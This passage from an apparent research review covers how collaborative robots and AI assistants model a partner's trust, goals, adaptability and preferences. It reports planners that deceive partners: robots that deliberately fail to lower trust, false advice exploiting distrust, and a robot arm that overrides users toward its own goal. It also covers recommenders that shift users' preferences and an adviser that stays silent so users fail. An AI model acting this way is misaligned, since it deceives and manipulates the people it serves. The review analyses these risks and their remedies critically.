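Too much trust is a problem if the robot is bad at handling the glass. If it drops the glass 90% of the time, letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, compared with 0 if she takes the glass herself. The robot arm cannot speak, so it cannot warn her. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues therefore allowed it to fail deliberately with any object, and reduced the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3.

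The resulting policy starts with the can to find out how far she trusts the robot. If she intervenes, her trust is already low and the robot doesn't need to fail on purpose. If she lets it carry on, it deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass, which she will then probably take herself. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 in reward. The robot recovers that loss if the failures lower the chance that she leaves the glass to it by about 12 percentage points (0.9/7.8 ≈ 0.12). With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the chance would have to fall by 38 points.

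Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy had a mean reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised her trust. Making trust the objective can therefore worsen the team's performance. The trust-maximising robot starts with the glass because, at the start, she is most likely to step in and a failure would damage her trust least.

No one has tried the deliberate failures on real participants in this task. They work in the model because it represents trust as a single number, so a failure with a bottle also makes her doubt the robot's grip on the glass. A real person might decide only that the robot is bad with bottles. Even if the trick works, it makes her view of the robot's skill with glasses more accurate by misleading her about its skill with bottles.

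Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, avoid some of this by modelling her belief about each of the robot's actions separately, as a count of the successes and failures she has seen. Their robot earns a calibration reward for the overlap between what she believes and the truth:

Σ_i min(p_i, q_i)

where *p_i* is the probability she gives to outcome *i* and *q_i* is its true probability. If she thinks the robot can pick up an item 90% of the time and the truth is 10%, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If she is right, it is 1. Pretending to be incapable of something easy would lower this reward. The robot can also act out an inability with a gesture instead of dropping anything. In a study with 28 people, pairs using this method earned more on a shopping task, and there was some evidence that people trusted the robot more.

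*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) treats trust in a medicine-delivery experiment as a hidden state that responds both to the robot's performance and to what it says after a failure (an apology, a promise, an explanation or a denial). *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes "trust satisficing", which takes into account how much trust the situation requires and leaves decisions that involve value judgments to people.

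The best policy also depends on how a distrustful person is assumed to behave. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans buildings for threats and recommends whether its partner should put on heavy protective gear. They compared the usual assumption, that someone who distrusts the robot ignores it and decides for herself, with the assumption that she does the opposite of what it recommends.

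Suppose a person follows the robot's advice with probability 0.1 and otherwise does the reverse. If the robot detects a threat and recommends the gear, she wears it 10% of the time. If it advises against the gear, she wears it 90% of the time. She then discovers that the advice was wrong, which lowers her trust and makes false advice work more reliably at the next building. A planner rewarded only for the mission therefore chooses to give false advice. Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for actions that gain trust, which was larger early in the mission, and report that it did not significantly reduce performance. All the people in their study were simulated, so the result reveals a risk in the planner but doesn't show how distrustful people behave.

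### How readily she changes course

In the joystick study described earlier, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated both the person's choice of bottle and her adaptability α. They used a bounded-memory model, which assumes that she responds only to the robot's last *k* actions and judges its goal by how well those actions fit each bottle. She switches with probability α if the robot clearly heads for the other bottle, and with probability α/2 if it moves straight ahead, which fits both bottles equally well.

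The robot applies the Bayes filter to α and her current goal jointly, because the same joystick command is evidence about both. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, she clearly wants the left bottle, and the robot moves right. If she pushes left again, the robot weights each value of α by 1 − α, and its mean estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second left push lowers the estimate to 0.17. If she had followed the robot at the first step, the estimate would have risen to 0.75.

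When two partners carry a table and pull in opposite directions, the table doesn't move, so the robot has a reason to give way to someone stubborn. A joystick user can't block the robot this way, because only the robot moves the arm. Reaching the robot's preferred bottle was worth 11 and reaching the other was worth 10, so without a further incentive the robot would ignore the user and go to the one it preferred. The researchers therefore added a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which the user can tell that the robot is pursuing a different goal from hers.

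These numbers determine how much resistance the robot will tolerate. Ignoring discounting, it loses 0.96 points over three steps of open disagreement, slightly less than the one point it gains from the better bottle. It will therefore override even someone who never gives in, provided it is close enough to its own goal. In simulation, a user with α = 0 sometimes began by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot inferred that she was stubborn, it was so close to its preferred bottle that it carried on.

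In the experiment, each of 51 people chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers made the other one the robot's preferred goal. Each person then did the task three times with one of three robots:

| Robot | What it did | People who switched to its goal at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Helped with whatever the person wanted | 2 of 17 |
| Mutual adaptation | Guided her if she seemed adaptable, otherwise gave way | 12 of 16 |
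| Fixed | Always went to its own preferred bottle | – |

With mutual adaptation, nine of the 16 people were still steering to the robot's bottle on the last trial. The fixed robot necessarily scored highest, because the score counted only which bottle the arm reached. But people trusted it significantly less than they trusted the mutual-adaptation robot, whose trust rating averaged 3.94 out of 5. The robot that followed the person was rated higher still, but not significantly. With 33 people in those two groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

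The robot's "better" bottle was better only by the robot's own reward function. Nikolaidis and colleagues recommend this arrangement for robots that know something their partners don't, and they wanted to imitate such a situation, for example one where a bottle is too heavy. But no bottle was too heavy, so the participants who switched had no reason of their own and did so only because the robot's arm kept pulling the other way.

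The participants may not have had a strong preference to begin with, since the bottles stood symmetrically on the table. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which acting on a choice changed people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robot can shift a near-arbitrary choice, but poor evidence about choices that people have strong feelings about.

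### Compliance, engagement and helpfulness

Later work has used the same structure for other variables. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) extended the frozen-lake game from their earlier pilot. Their robot represents a person's compliance with beta distributions, in effect counting how often the person has accepted or resisted its interventions.

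In the first study, 30 people played with robots that intervened in different ways. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people liked that robot least. They preferred one that interrupted them and explained why, although the explanations didn't improve scores. In a second study, with 28 people, a robot that adapted to each person's compliance scored higher than one with a fixed rule, and 68% of those included in the analysis liked it best.

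The second study also included an adversarial robot that used the same method but planned to minimize the team's score, and it kept people from reaching the goal. A good model of when someone will comply is just as useful to a system working against that person.

*When not to help* applies the approach to an AI adviser whose user may stop paying attention. On her own, the user is always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Her engagement is the probability that she follows the advice, which in this model is always correct. Unneeded advice multiplies her engagement by 0.7. Advice that saves her from a mistake closes 30% of the gap between her engagement and 1, as does any mistake she makes on her own.

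Five consecutive unnecessary tips reduce the probability that she is fully engaged to 0.17. If she then faces an unfamiliar task, she gets it right only 42% of the time, even with advice. If the adviser had stayed silent until then, she would have followed the advice every time. The planner needs no separate penalty for unnecessary tips because it already accounts for their effect on her later decisions. In a simulated run of 100 decisions, she was right 91% of the time with the planner's timing, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The planner's advantage over constant advice disappears if she is right only 80% of the time on familiar tasks, because always advising her is then the best policy.

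The update rule gives the adviser an awkward incentive to stay silent on an unfamiliar task, since the human will probably get the task wrong and learn to listen. Starting from 0.5, her engagement afterwards averages 0.605 if the adviser stays silent and 0.56 if it speaks. The planner seems not to have exploited this, because letting her fail loses too much at once, but different rewards could make silence worthwhile. All the results come from simulations, which assume that she can tell how she would have done without advice.

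In *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to make people more helpful. In their online game, a person and a robot collect separate tokens, and one of them sometimes gets trapped in a room until the other gives up time to open the door. The robot decides whether to free the person and, when it is trapped itself, whether to flash a signal. Among 540 people, the odds of helping the robot were about ten times as high if the robot helped them. Signalling had no statistically significant effect.

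The hidden state is the person's willingness to help, which has four levels. Nobody can observe these levels, so the researchers learned the model with expectation maximisation. This method estimates how likely each person was to be at each level, refits the probabilities of moving between levels and of helping, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The researchers labelled the levels afterwards, from "non-prosocial" to "high-prosocial".

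The reward differs from the earlier ones because most of it depends directly on the hidden state. Helping or signalling loses 15 points each time. In the setting the researchers tested on people, the four levels are worth about 0, 3, 14 and 41 points per encounter. The robot therefore earns these points for the level she has reached, whether or not it ever needs her help.

Zahedi and colleagues compared the planner with four simpler strategies, with 20 people for each. The planner collected about 13 more tokens per round than a robot that never helped or signalled, and five to six more than a robot that returned favours or one that looked only a step ahead. In this game, though, it only tied with a robot that always helped and signalled, which needed no model of anyone's character. People helped the planner somewhat more often than they helped that robot, but the difference wasn't statistically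 significant. Zahedi and colleagues point out that their planner, unlike that robot, can hold back when helping would mean giving up too much.

### When changing her pays

The reward in all these planners can favour manipulating the person. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) defines manipulation as exploiting how people think or feel to steer them in ways that mainly serve the system or its designers. Influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves her free to refuse.

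The robot that fails on purpose serves its partner's goal, since she doesn't want broken glass, but it isn't transparent. The joystick robot lets most of its stubborn users refuse, and the researchers warned people that it might not follow their commands, but it promotes its own goal. Zahedi and colleagues' robot promotes a trait that its designers chose. They recommend telling people that the robot adapts to them, letting them opt out and keeping its influence to the minimum necessary, but their planner doesn't enforce any of this as a constraint.

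In the trust and engagement models, at least, the reward for a task doesn't depend on the hidden variable. A cleared table is worth the same whether she trusts the robot or not, so changing her trust is only a means. The difficulty is greater when the assistant can change the preferences by which she judges the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a dynamic-reward MDP:

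⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now describes how the reward parameter changes as well as how the world changes. Each θ stands for everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including her beliefs and emotions.

Their main example is a system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theory videos. Bob hates the first one and scores it at −100, but watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at the time, two later videos more than make up for the first, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon longer than two steps. Recommender systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this objective.

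Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the system can switch a person from one set of preferences to another but cannot switch them back. If the average score per step is higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch, because the gain keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds any one-off loss from persuading the person.

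Planning over a shorter horizon removes the incentive for slow persuasion but can create others. Clickbait, for example, scores well at first but later makes the user lose trust in the recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss, so it picks the clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would avoid.

### What each remedy gives up

The alternative is to decide explicitly which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so and find a problem with every one:

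| Objective | How it judges each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By her preferences at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | By her preferences at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial | By her preferences at the start | Holds her to views she might have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the assistant | Cannot help her improve on that path, and may still influence her |
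| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but her preferences must develop as they would have without the assistant | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | As real-time, looking one step ahead | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the assistant may still move her away from it |
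| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The initial-preference objective can still lead the assistant to influence people, although it looks the safest because the assistant seems to gain nothing by changing preferences that don't count. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one, even if he changes his mind by chance. The assistant may also change someone to give him what he first wanted. Derek, in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that honours his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, even though he now scores every step at −10.

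ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that for every reachable θ

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing)

where EU_θ(π) is the total reward that policy π is expected to earn when θ judges every step. Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that no other passing policy beats for some θ without doing worse for another. This permits influence, as long as no version of the person would rather the assistant had done nothing. A tutor or a therapy chatbot could qualify. For Bob, only inaction does, since his two selves disagree about every video.

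Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows all the possible preferences and how they change. Real designers would have to learn both, but the conflicts between objectives arise even with perfect knowledge. The tiny examples prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would.

Several of the remedies also need a definition of what it means for the assistant to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran argue that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use and the questions others ask them, so any system that structures an interaction has some influence on those preferences. They would therefore have designers govern how preferences develop, so that people endorse the changes on reflection.

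In the joystick robot example, the result of the ParetoUD test depends on the baseline. Suppose the person starts out preferring the left bottle, could come to prefer the right one, and would always rather have either than none. If doing nothing means leaving the arm still, fetching the right bottle passes the test, because both versions of her are better off. If doing nothing means obeying the joystick, fetching the right bottle fails, because her original self would have had the left one.

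## Partners whose way of working is unknown

In the joystick task, the person and the robot disagreed about which bottle to fetch. An assistant can get in its partner's way even when it knows exactly what she wants, because many tasks have several equally good methods, and these work only if both partners use the same one.

Suppose a person and an assistant are making soup in a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor, too narrow for two cooks to pass. On each trip, both choose a direction. Both earn 3 if they go the same way round and 1 if they meet head-on:

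| | Assistant goes clockwise | Assistant goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Person goes clockwise | 3 | 1 |
| Person goes anticlockwise | 1 | 3 |

Each direction is a convention, one of several equally workable ways for a team to divide or order a task. A cook who always goes clockwise and an assistant that always goes anticlockwise each earn 3 per trip with a partner who goes the same way, but only 1 with each other. Both are competent and know the goal. In their 2017 overview, Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that most real-world problems have several equilibria even when the reward is shared, and that without some signal nobody can know which one the players will choose.

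### Agents that had met only themselves

In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies all learn the same convention, so the agent never meets a partner with a different one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain that this matters less in competitive games like Go, because the agent gains when an opponent plays worse than it expected, whereas a teammate who does so leaves both worse off.

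To test this, the researchers built a simplified version of Overcooked in which players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. They recorded about 16 games by pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the recordings. One model was a practice partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a person during testing. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far lower with the stand-in, where they struggled to match an agent that simply imitated people. The agent that had practised with a human model did much better with the stand-in.

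The difference was smaller with real people. Sixty participants each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent with human practice scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best of the others in two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded 41 games, many of them from people who seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the p-value was 0.06.

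Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by learning the agents' habits. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, and sometimes waited for the person to serve soup from it while that person was filling the other. The agent with human practice used both pots and could either lead or follow.

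### A list of types

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies agents that have to work with unfamiliar partners without agreeing on anything beforehand. In the traditional method, the assistant has a list of partner types, each with its own policy, and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which type its partner is, as it would for goals.

Suppose the assistant's list contains a clockwise type and an anticlockwise type, and each goes its usual way 90% of the time. If the assistant starts from even odds, one clockwise trip raises its belief that the person is the clockwise type to 0.9. If the person is one of these types, the assistant will usually lose at most one trip.

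The designer still needs a list of partner types. In 2014, Nikolaidis and colleagues derived one from recordings of a task in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Eighteen people swapped roles with the robot and each showed it three times how they would like it to drill. The researchers described each type by a table of the probability of each action given the previous one. Their algorithm starts with random tables, assigns each of the 54 recordings to the table that makes it most probable, and recalculates the tables by counting. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

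Adding types always lets the tables fit the recordings at least as well, so the researchers tried between two and ten types and chose the number with the highest value of

log-likelihood − (K/2) · log n

where K is the number of free probabilities in all the tables and n is the number of recordings. They found two types. "Safe" people wanted every screw in place before the robot started drilling, and "efficient" people wanted it to drill each screw straight away. When the researchers held out one person at a time, the algorithm's classification agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time.

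The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each type of partner. Grouping people by type helped when simulated partners departed from what they had demonstrated. The robot's score held steady because it had also learned from others of the same type. A robot that had learned only from that partner's demonstrations did worse.

*Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar belief to the order in which a person does the parts of a shared job. The assistant keeps a probability for each subtask she might be heading for, and a neural network uses those probabilities to choose the assistant's actions. The assistant observes where she is but not which actions she takes, so it adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have brought her there. When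 she finishes a subtask, her earlier route no longer indicates where she is going, so the assistant replaces its belief with a new prediction, made by simulating what she would do from there.

### When her type is missing

As with candidate goals, the probabilities of the listed types add up to 1 even if none of the types fits the partner. Suppose the assistant knows only the two types above, but the cook in the ring-shaped kitchen alternates between carrying onions clockwise and plates anticlockwise.

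On the first trip, the assistant has to guess, which earns 2 on average. It sees her go clockwise, becomes 90% sure that she is the clockwise type, and goes clockwise on the second trip, but she goes the other way. They earn 1, and its belief returns to 1/2. The same thing happens on every later pair of trips, so they average 1.5 per trip. An assistant that knew her rule would earn 3 per trip. One that ignored her and always went clockwise would average 2, so inference with the wrong list can be worse than no inference.

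### A learned code

Instead of choosing from a list, an assistant can describe its partner by a code, a short vector of numbers *z* that can vary continuously. One network, the encoder, reads a stretch of play τ and produces a distribution over codes, q(z | τ). Another, the decoder, uses a code to predict what the partner will do. A common way to train the pair, the variational autoencoder, maximises the average of

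Σ_t log p(a_t | z, h_t) − w · KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))

Here a_t is the partner's action at step *t*, and h_t is her history up to that point. The first term is high if the code makes her actions easy to predict. KL measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a simple bell-shaped one, p(z), and *w* sets the weight of this penalty. Keeping the two distributions close lets a designer draw a random code from p(z) and use the decoder to simulate a plausible new partner.

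Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, use codes for people who change their approach from one encounter to the next. In one of their tasks, a person and a robot arm each build a tower of blocks, and the robot earns reward if its tower matches hers. Her strategy *z* is fixed during an encounter and then changes according to a rule *f*:

z_next = f(z, τ)

where τ is what the robot experienced in the encounter. One person might copy the robot's last choice, another might do the opposite, and a third might ignore it. An earlier method called LILI assumes that everyone follows the same rule. Parekh and Losey's method, RILI, allows the rule to differ between people and to change over time. A code of this kind could in principle represent the cook who alternates, because her rule is simply to switch direction each time.

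The RILI robot observes only its own states, actions and rewards, and it learns to steer people towards strategies that increase its reward, such as using blocks it can easily reach. It received more reward than earlier methods in two studies with people, a game of tag and the tower task, where each person had 30 encounters with the robot. Parekh and Losey also derive a probable lower limit on its reward with new partners, which applies only if those partners come from the same distribution as the ones already tested.

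A code can also produce a list of types. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, trained an encoder and decoder on games between simulated cooks, some of which had earned extra reward for particular habits such as boiling rice or washing dishes. They grouped the codes into clusters and trained an assistant to respond to each cluster. During a game, the assistant gives each cluster *c* a weight w_c and updates it in two steps whenever the partner acts:

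w_c ← w_c · exp(−η · loss_c), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

w_c ← (1 − ε) · w_c + ε/K

The loss is −log of the probability that the cluster's decoder gave to the partner's action, η is a learning rate, and K is the number of clusters. With η = 1, the first step is exactly Bayes' rule. The second step works like the prediction step of a Bayes filter in which the partner has just picked a new type at random with probability ε. When Li and colleagues swapped partners halfway through a game, a version without the second step kept using the first partner's type and scored noticeably lower in the second half.

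They argue that, with an unfamiliar partner, an assistant using this method does no worse than it would by giving the best response to the most similar type it knows. This seems too strong, because guarantees of this kind normally limit the assistant's prediction errors, while the assistant acts on whichever cluster currently has the most weight. In the ring-shaped kitchen with two types and ε = 0.1, the second step makes the assistant follow the alternating cook's last move even more closely. After the first trip, the assistant and the cook collide every time and earn 1 per trip, although the best response to either type would average 2.

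### Practice with many partners

A designer can also leave out the partner variable and train the assistant with varied partners. Strouse and colleagues introduced one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, in 2021. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The designer trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves each one at the beginning, middle and end of its training. This gives a pool of partners with different conventions and levels of skill. The assistant then trains with partners drawn at random from this frozen pool. It isn't told which partner it has, so any belief about the partner stays implicit in the network's memory.

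Networks do form such beliefs under some conditions. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained recurrent networks to play Overcooked with simulated partners who worked at different speeds on two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The agent could choose which subtask its partner did. It earned more reward than either an agent without memory or an agent trained with a single partner.

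The researchers then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate the partner's speeds from the network's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game and improved as it went on. They were most accurate for the agent that had trained with many partners and could assign subtasks, and much less accurate for one that had trained with the same partners but couldn't influence what they did. So varied practice isn't enough to ensure that the network keeps track of a trait, because the trait also has to matter for the agent's own choices.

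The pool can lack an important kind of partner, just as a list can. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. Self-play agents learn to make the soup that scores highest, so every partner in the pool makes onion soup, however many random starting points the designer uses. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the assistant spoils it. The paper adds partners to the pool whose preferences lower the score.

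Other researchers have looked for conventions that self-play tends to miss. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent trained on several conventions by having 25 people play with it in the ring-shaped kitchen. Of four agents, only this one beat the average score of people playing with an expert human. Ordinary self-play had found a convention that suited only half of the situations in which the choice of convention mattered.

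Generative methods create new partners during training. GAMMA, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws a random code at the start of each practice game and lets a decoder play as the partner, so the assistant also meets partners who are in between the recorded ones. GOAT, from *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), adds an adversary that searches for codes with a large value of

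(partner's score with itself) − (partner's score with the assistant)

The first term forces the adversary to find capable partners whom the assistant handles badly. Without it, the adversary could just pick partners who can't cook.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

These methods usually train a separate assistant for each kitchen. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that an agent trained on many kitchens might need more general habits, and that self-play could then work better with people. Jha and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that self-play across many generated kitchens helped agents work with new people.

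Yet Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained this way still develop private conventions. The agents did well in new locations but less well with new partners on a simple task where two agents have to meet at the same goal. When the location and the partner were both new, they scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own agent, which had trained with a pool of partners across many locations.

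For Overcooked, the researchers trained six self-play partners across generated kitchens and saved each one at three stages. The assistant then trained with this pool across many kitchens and learned to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner. Agents trained without this prediction task coordinated clearly worse with independently trained copies.

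Seventy-three people played one game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in the one where they played. The new agent earned significantly more than each of the other five, and participants rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating. This is strong evidence that varied practice can replace familiarity with a particular kitchen, although both kitchens belong to the same simple game.

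The assistant also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it was holding an onion near a pot that needed two more onions, while a farther pot needed only one. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to bring the last onion, but with a weak partner, it tended to walk to the farther pot to make sure at least one soup started cooking.

### Partners who walk out of view

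In most of these studies, the assistant can see the whole kitchen. In a real building, a partner may walk behind a wall, and the assistant then stops getting evidence about how she works just when it has to guess what she is doing. Yang and colleagues studied this in a burrito-making game where each player sees only a 7 × 7 window around themselves.

A separate recurrent network produces the assistant's explicit belief about the partner, which has three parts. The first gives the probability that she is in each small region of the map now or will be there within the next 20 steps. The second predicts her next few actions, and the third predicts her longer-term tendencies. The training targets for location combine where she went with everywhere she could have reached since the assistant last saw her, which discourages false certainty. The policy receives a summary of the belief and a measure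 of uncertainty about her location.

The researchers also improved the simulated partners that the assistant trains with. If an encoder sees only one player's window, two different ways of working can look the same, and the codes for them overlap. They therefore trained a first encoder on both players' windows, then taught a second one to produce similar codes from a single window. The table shows what each change contributed in an open kitchen, with 12 simulated partners that the assistant hadn't trained with:

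| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| GAMMA | 163 |
| GAMMA with the better partner generator | 182 |
| GAMMA with the explicit belief | 183 |
| Both changes | 249 |
| GAMMA with a larger network | 146 |
| GAMMA that also learns to predict the partner in its main network | 89 |

Each change alone helps a little, and the two together help a lot. The last two rows suggest that the improvement doesn't come just from a larger network or from any kind of prediction task. When the researchers disconnected the belief from the policy, the assistant's performance fell most with the partners who were out of view most often.

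Sixty-six people then played a two-minute game with each of three assistants, seeing only their own window. They averaged 476.0 points with the new assistant, 370.4 with GOAT and 355.7 with GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 liked the new one best. Training the belief network requires the partner's true positions and actions, which are easy to get from a simulator, but someone would have to record them in a real home or workplace.

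### The assistant's pace

A partner's way of working includes how fast she acts. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, ran two studies in which people each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same self-play policy. In one study, with 91 people, the policy acted on every frame of the game. In the other, with 85 people, it paused between actions for as long as people typically do.

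The researchers divided each mixed team's score by that of the better of two alternatives, a pair of people or a pair of AI agents. The ratio was 0.13 with agents at full speed and 0.75 with agents slowed to human speed. Most of this increase probably came from slowing the AI pairs, which removed their large lead over human pairs. The researchers report that slowing the agent didn't improve the mixed teams' total score, but it did change how the work was divided. People did more of every kind of work than the fast agent did, whereas the slow agent did more of the onion work and people did more of the plating and serving.

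The policy had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so it had no experience with partners moving at normal human speed. A pool of partners can vary in convention and skill and still include none that move at this speed. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in their study with people by limiting their agents to the average human pace.

### Data, adaptation and inspection

No study has compared a list of types, a learned code and memory alone under the same conditions, but the published systems differ widely in what they need:

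| | List of types | Learned code | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 54 recordings from 18 people for the drilling task | Many games, usually between simulated partners | A varied pool and long practice |
| Adaptation | After one or a few telling actions, if her type is listed | During a game, or over several encounters with RILI | During a game, as the memory fills |
| Inspection | The designer can read and correct the belief | Partly, through the clusters or the decoder's predictions | Only with probes |

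The amounts of data differ greatly, though they aren't fully comparable because a drilling task with three screws is much simpler than Overcooked. Yang and colleagues trained their partner generator for the burrito game on 1,728 recorded games, and Zhang and colleagues gave each agent three billion steps of practice. Simulated practice is easier to obtain than recordings of people, so needing more of it may not matter to a designer with a good simulator.

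Li and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether inferring a partner's type helps. In simulation, their assistant averaged 431 points over four kitchens, compared with 323 for GAMMA and 195 for an agent trained directly with the pool. In the kitchen where each cook must keep to a fixed role, their assistant scored lowest, with 28 points to GAMMA's 41 and the directly trained agent's 70. They suggest that adapting to many kinds of partner is a disadvantage when the task allows only one division of labour. In their study with 119 people in three of the kitchens, their assistant scored significantly higher than the other two agents.

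As with beliefs about goals, an engineer can correct an explicit type more easily than a network's memory. A worker in the drilling task could also tell the robot her type. Probes can recover some of what a network's memory contains. Zhang and colleagues trained one to tell whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, then applied it to their human participants. People whom it classed as late-stage reported the most experience with Overcooked, but the classes matched reported experience only loosely. A probe can detect only what the researcher has labels for. This one estimates skill, so researchers would need another probe and a new set of labelled partners to find out which way round the kitchen the assistant expects a person to go.

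## Language-model assistants and the user's unstated intent

A chatbot user reveals what she wants mostly through what she writes, whereas a partner in a kitchen reveals it mostly through her actions. The user often writes less than the assistant needs. In one shopping test, a user who wants a toy excavator for a small child begins with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can ask a question, search for toys or recommend one straight away, a choice much like the one in the two-dish example.

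### A conversation as a POMDP

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, define the state of a conversation at turn *t* as

(x*, i_t, h_t)

Here x* is the exact task the user wants done, which stays fixed. Her current intent, i_t, is the part of the task that she has worked out or expressed so far, and h_t is the conversation. The assistant sees only h_t. It can either send a message or start the task, which ends the episode. Her reply depends on her intent and the assistant's last message, and her intent then develops further. In this model, a question can therefore help her form her intent as well as reveal it.

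Many assistants also use tools. *U-Fold* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that look up and change records for customers. The state combines the contents of the database with the state of the user, the actions are tool calls and replies, and the observations are tool outputs and the user's messages. The assistant can look up which orders a customer has placed, but usually only the customer can tell it which one she wants to return.

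In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) allow the user's intent to change. An intent consists of a function, such as finding a restaurant, and its details, such as the city. The user may reveal a detail (she is vegan), revise one (narrowing New York to Brooklyn) or switch to a related function (booking a table). A revealed detail is new evidence about an unchanged hidden state, but revisions and switches change that state, so a Bayes filter would have to allow for them in its prediction step.

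### Leaving the belief in the context

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from its context, the text it has received so far. In the simplest design, developers put the whole conversation into the context and the model writes the next message. Any belief about the user's intent is implicit in the numbers the model computes from the text, since no part of the system stores probabilities for the possible intents.

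The context grows with every message and tool output, so developers often replace older parts with a summary. This can lose details that seem irrelevant until the user changes her plans. Su and colleagues therefore store the full record and write a new summary after each message from the user. In one call, the model lists her current goals, constraints and preferences and writes a to-do list. In another, it selects the tool outputs that matter for the to-do list. The agent then works from this shorter context.

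With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the model and GPT-4.1 simulating the users, this method raised the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points across nine customer-service and booking domains, compared with keeping the whole history in the context. It beat IterResearch, which repeatedly compresses the history, by 27 points. IterResearch was built for research tasks with a single goal, so the comparison mainly shows that a summary good enough for one purpose can fail badly for another.

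A summary of this kind expresses a belief in words, but it usually gives one reading of the user's intent and omits how likely the alternatives are, so the assistant has little basis for deciding whether a question is worth asking. Researchers can still ask a model for its probabilities. After each turn, Dai and colleagues had models rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that the list couldn't reveal anything in the main one. But the ranking a model gives when asked may not determine its next message.

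### Keeping an explicit belief

Alternatively, an assistant can list the user's possible intents and update their probabilities with Bayes' rule. This requires the probability of each message under each intent, which nobody could write down by hand for every sentence. A language model can supply these probabilities because it assigns a probability to any sentence in any context.

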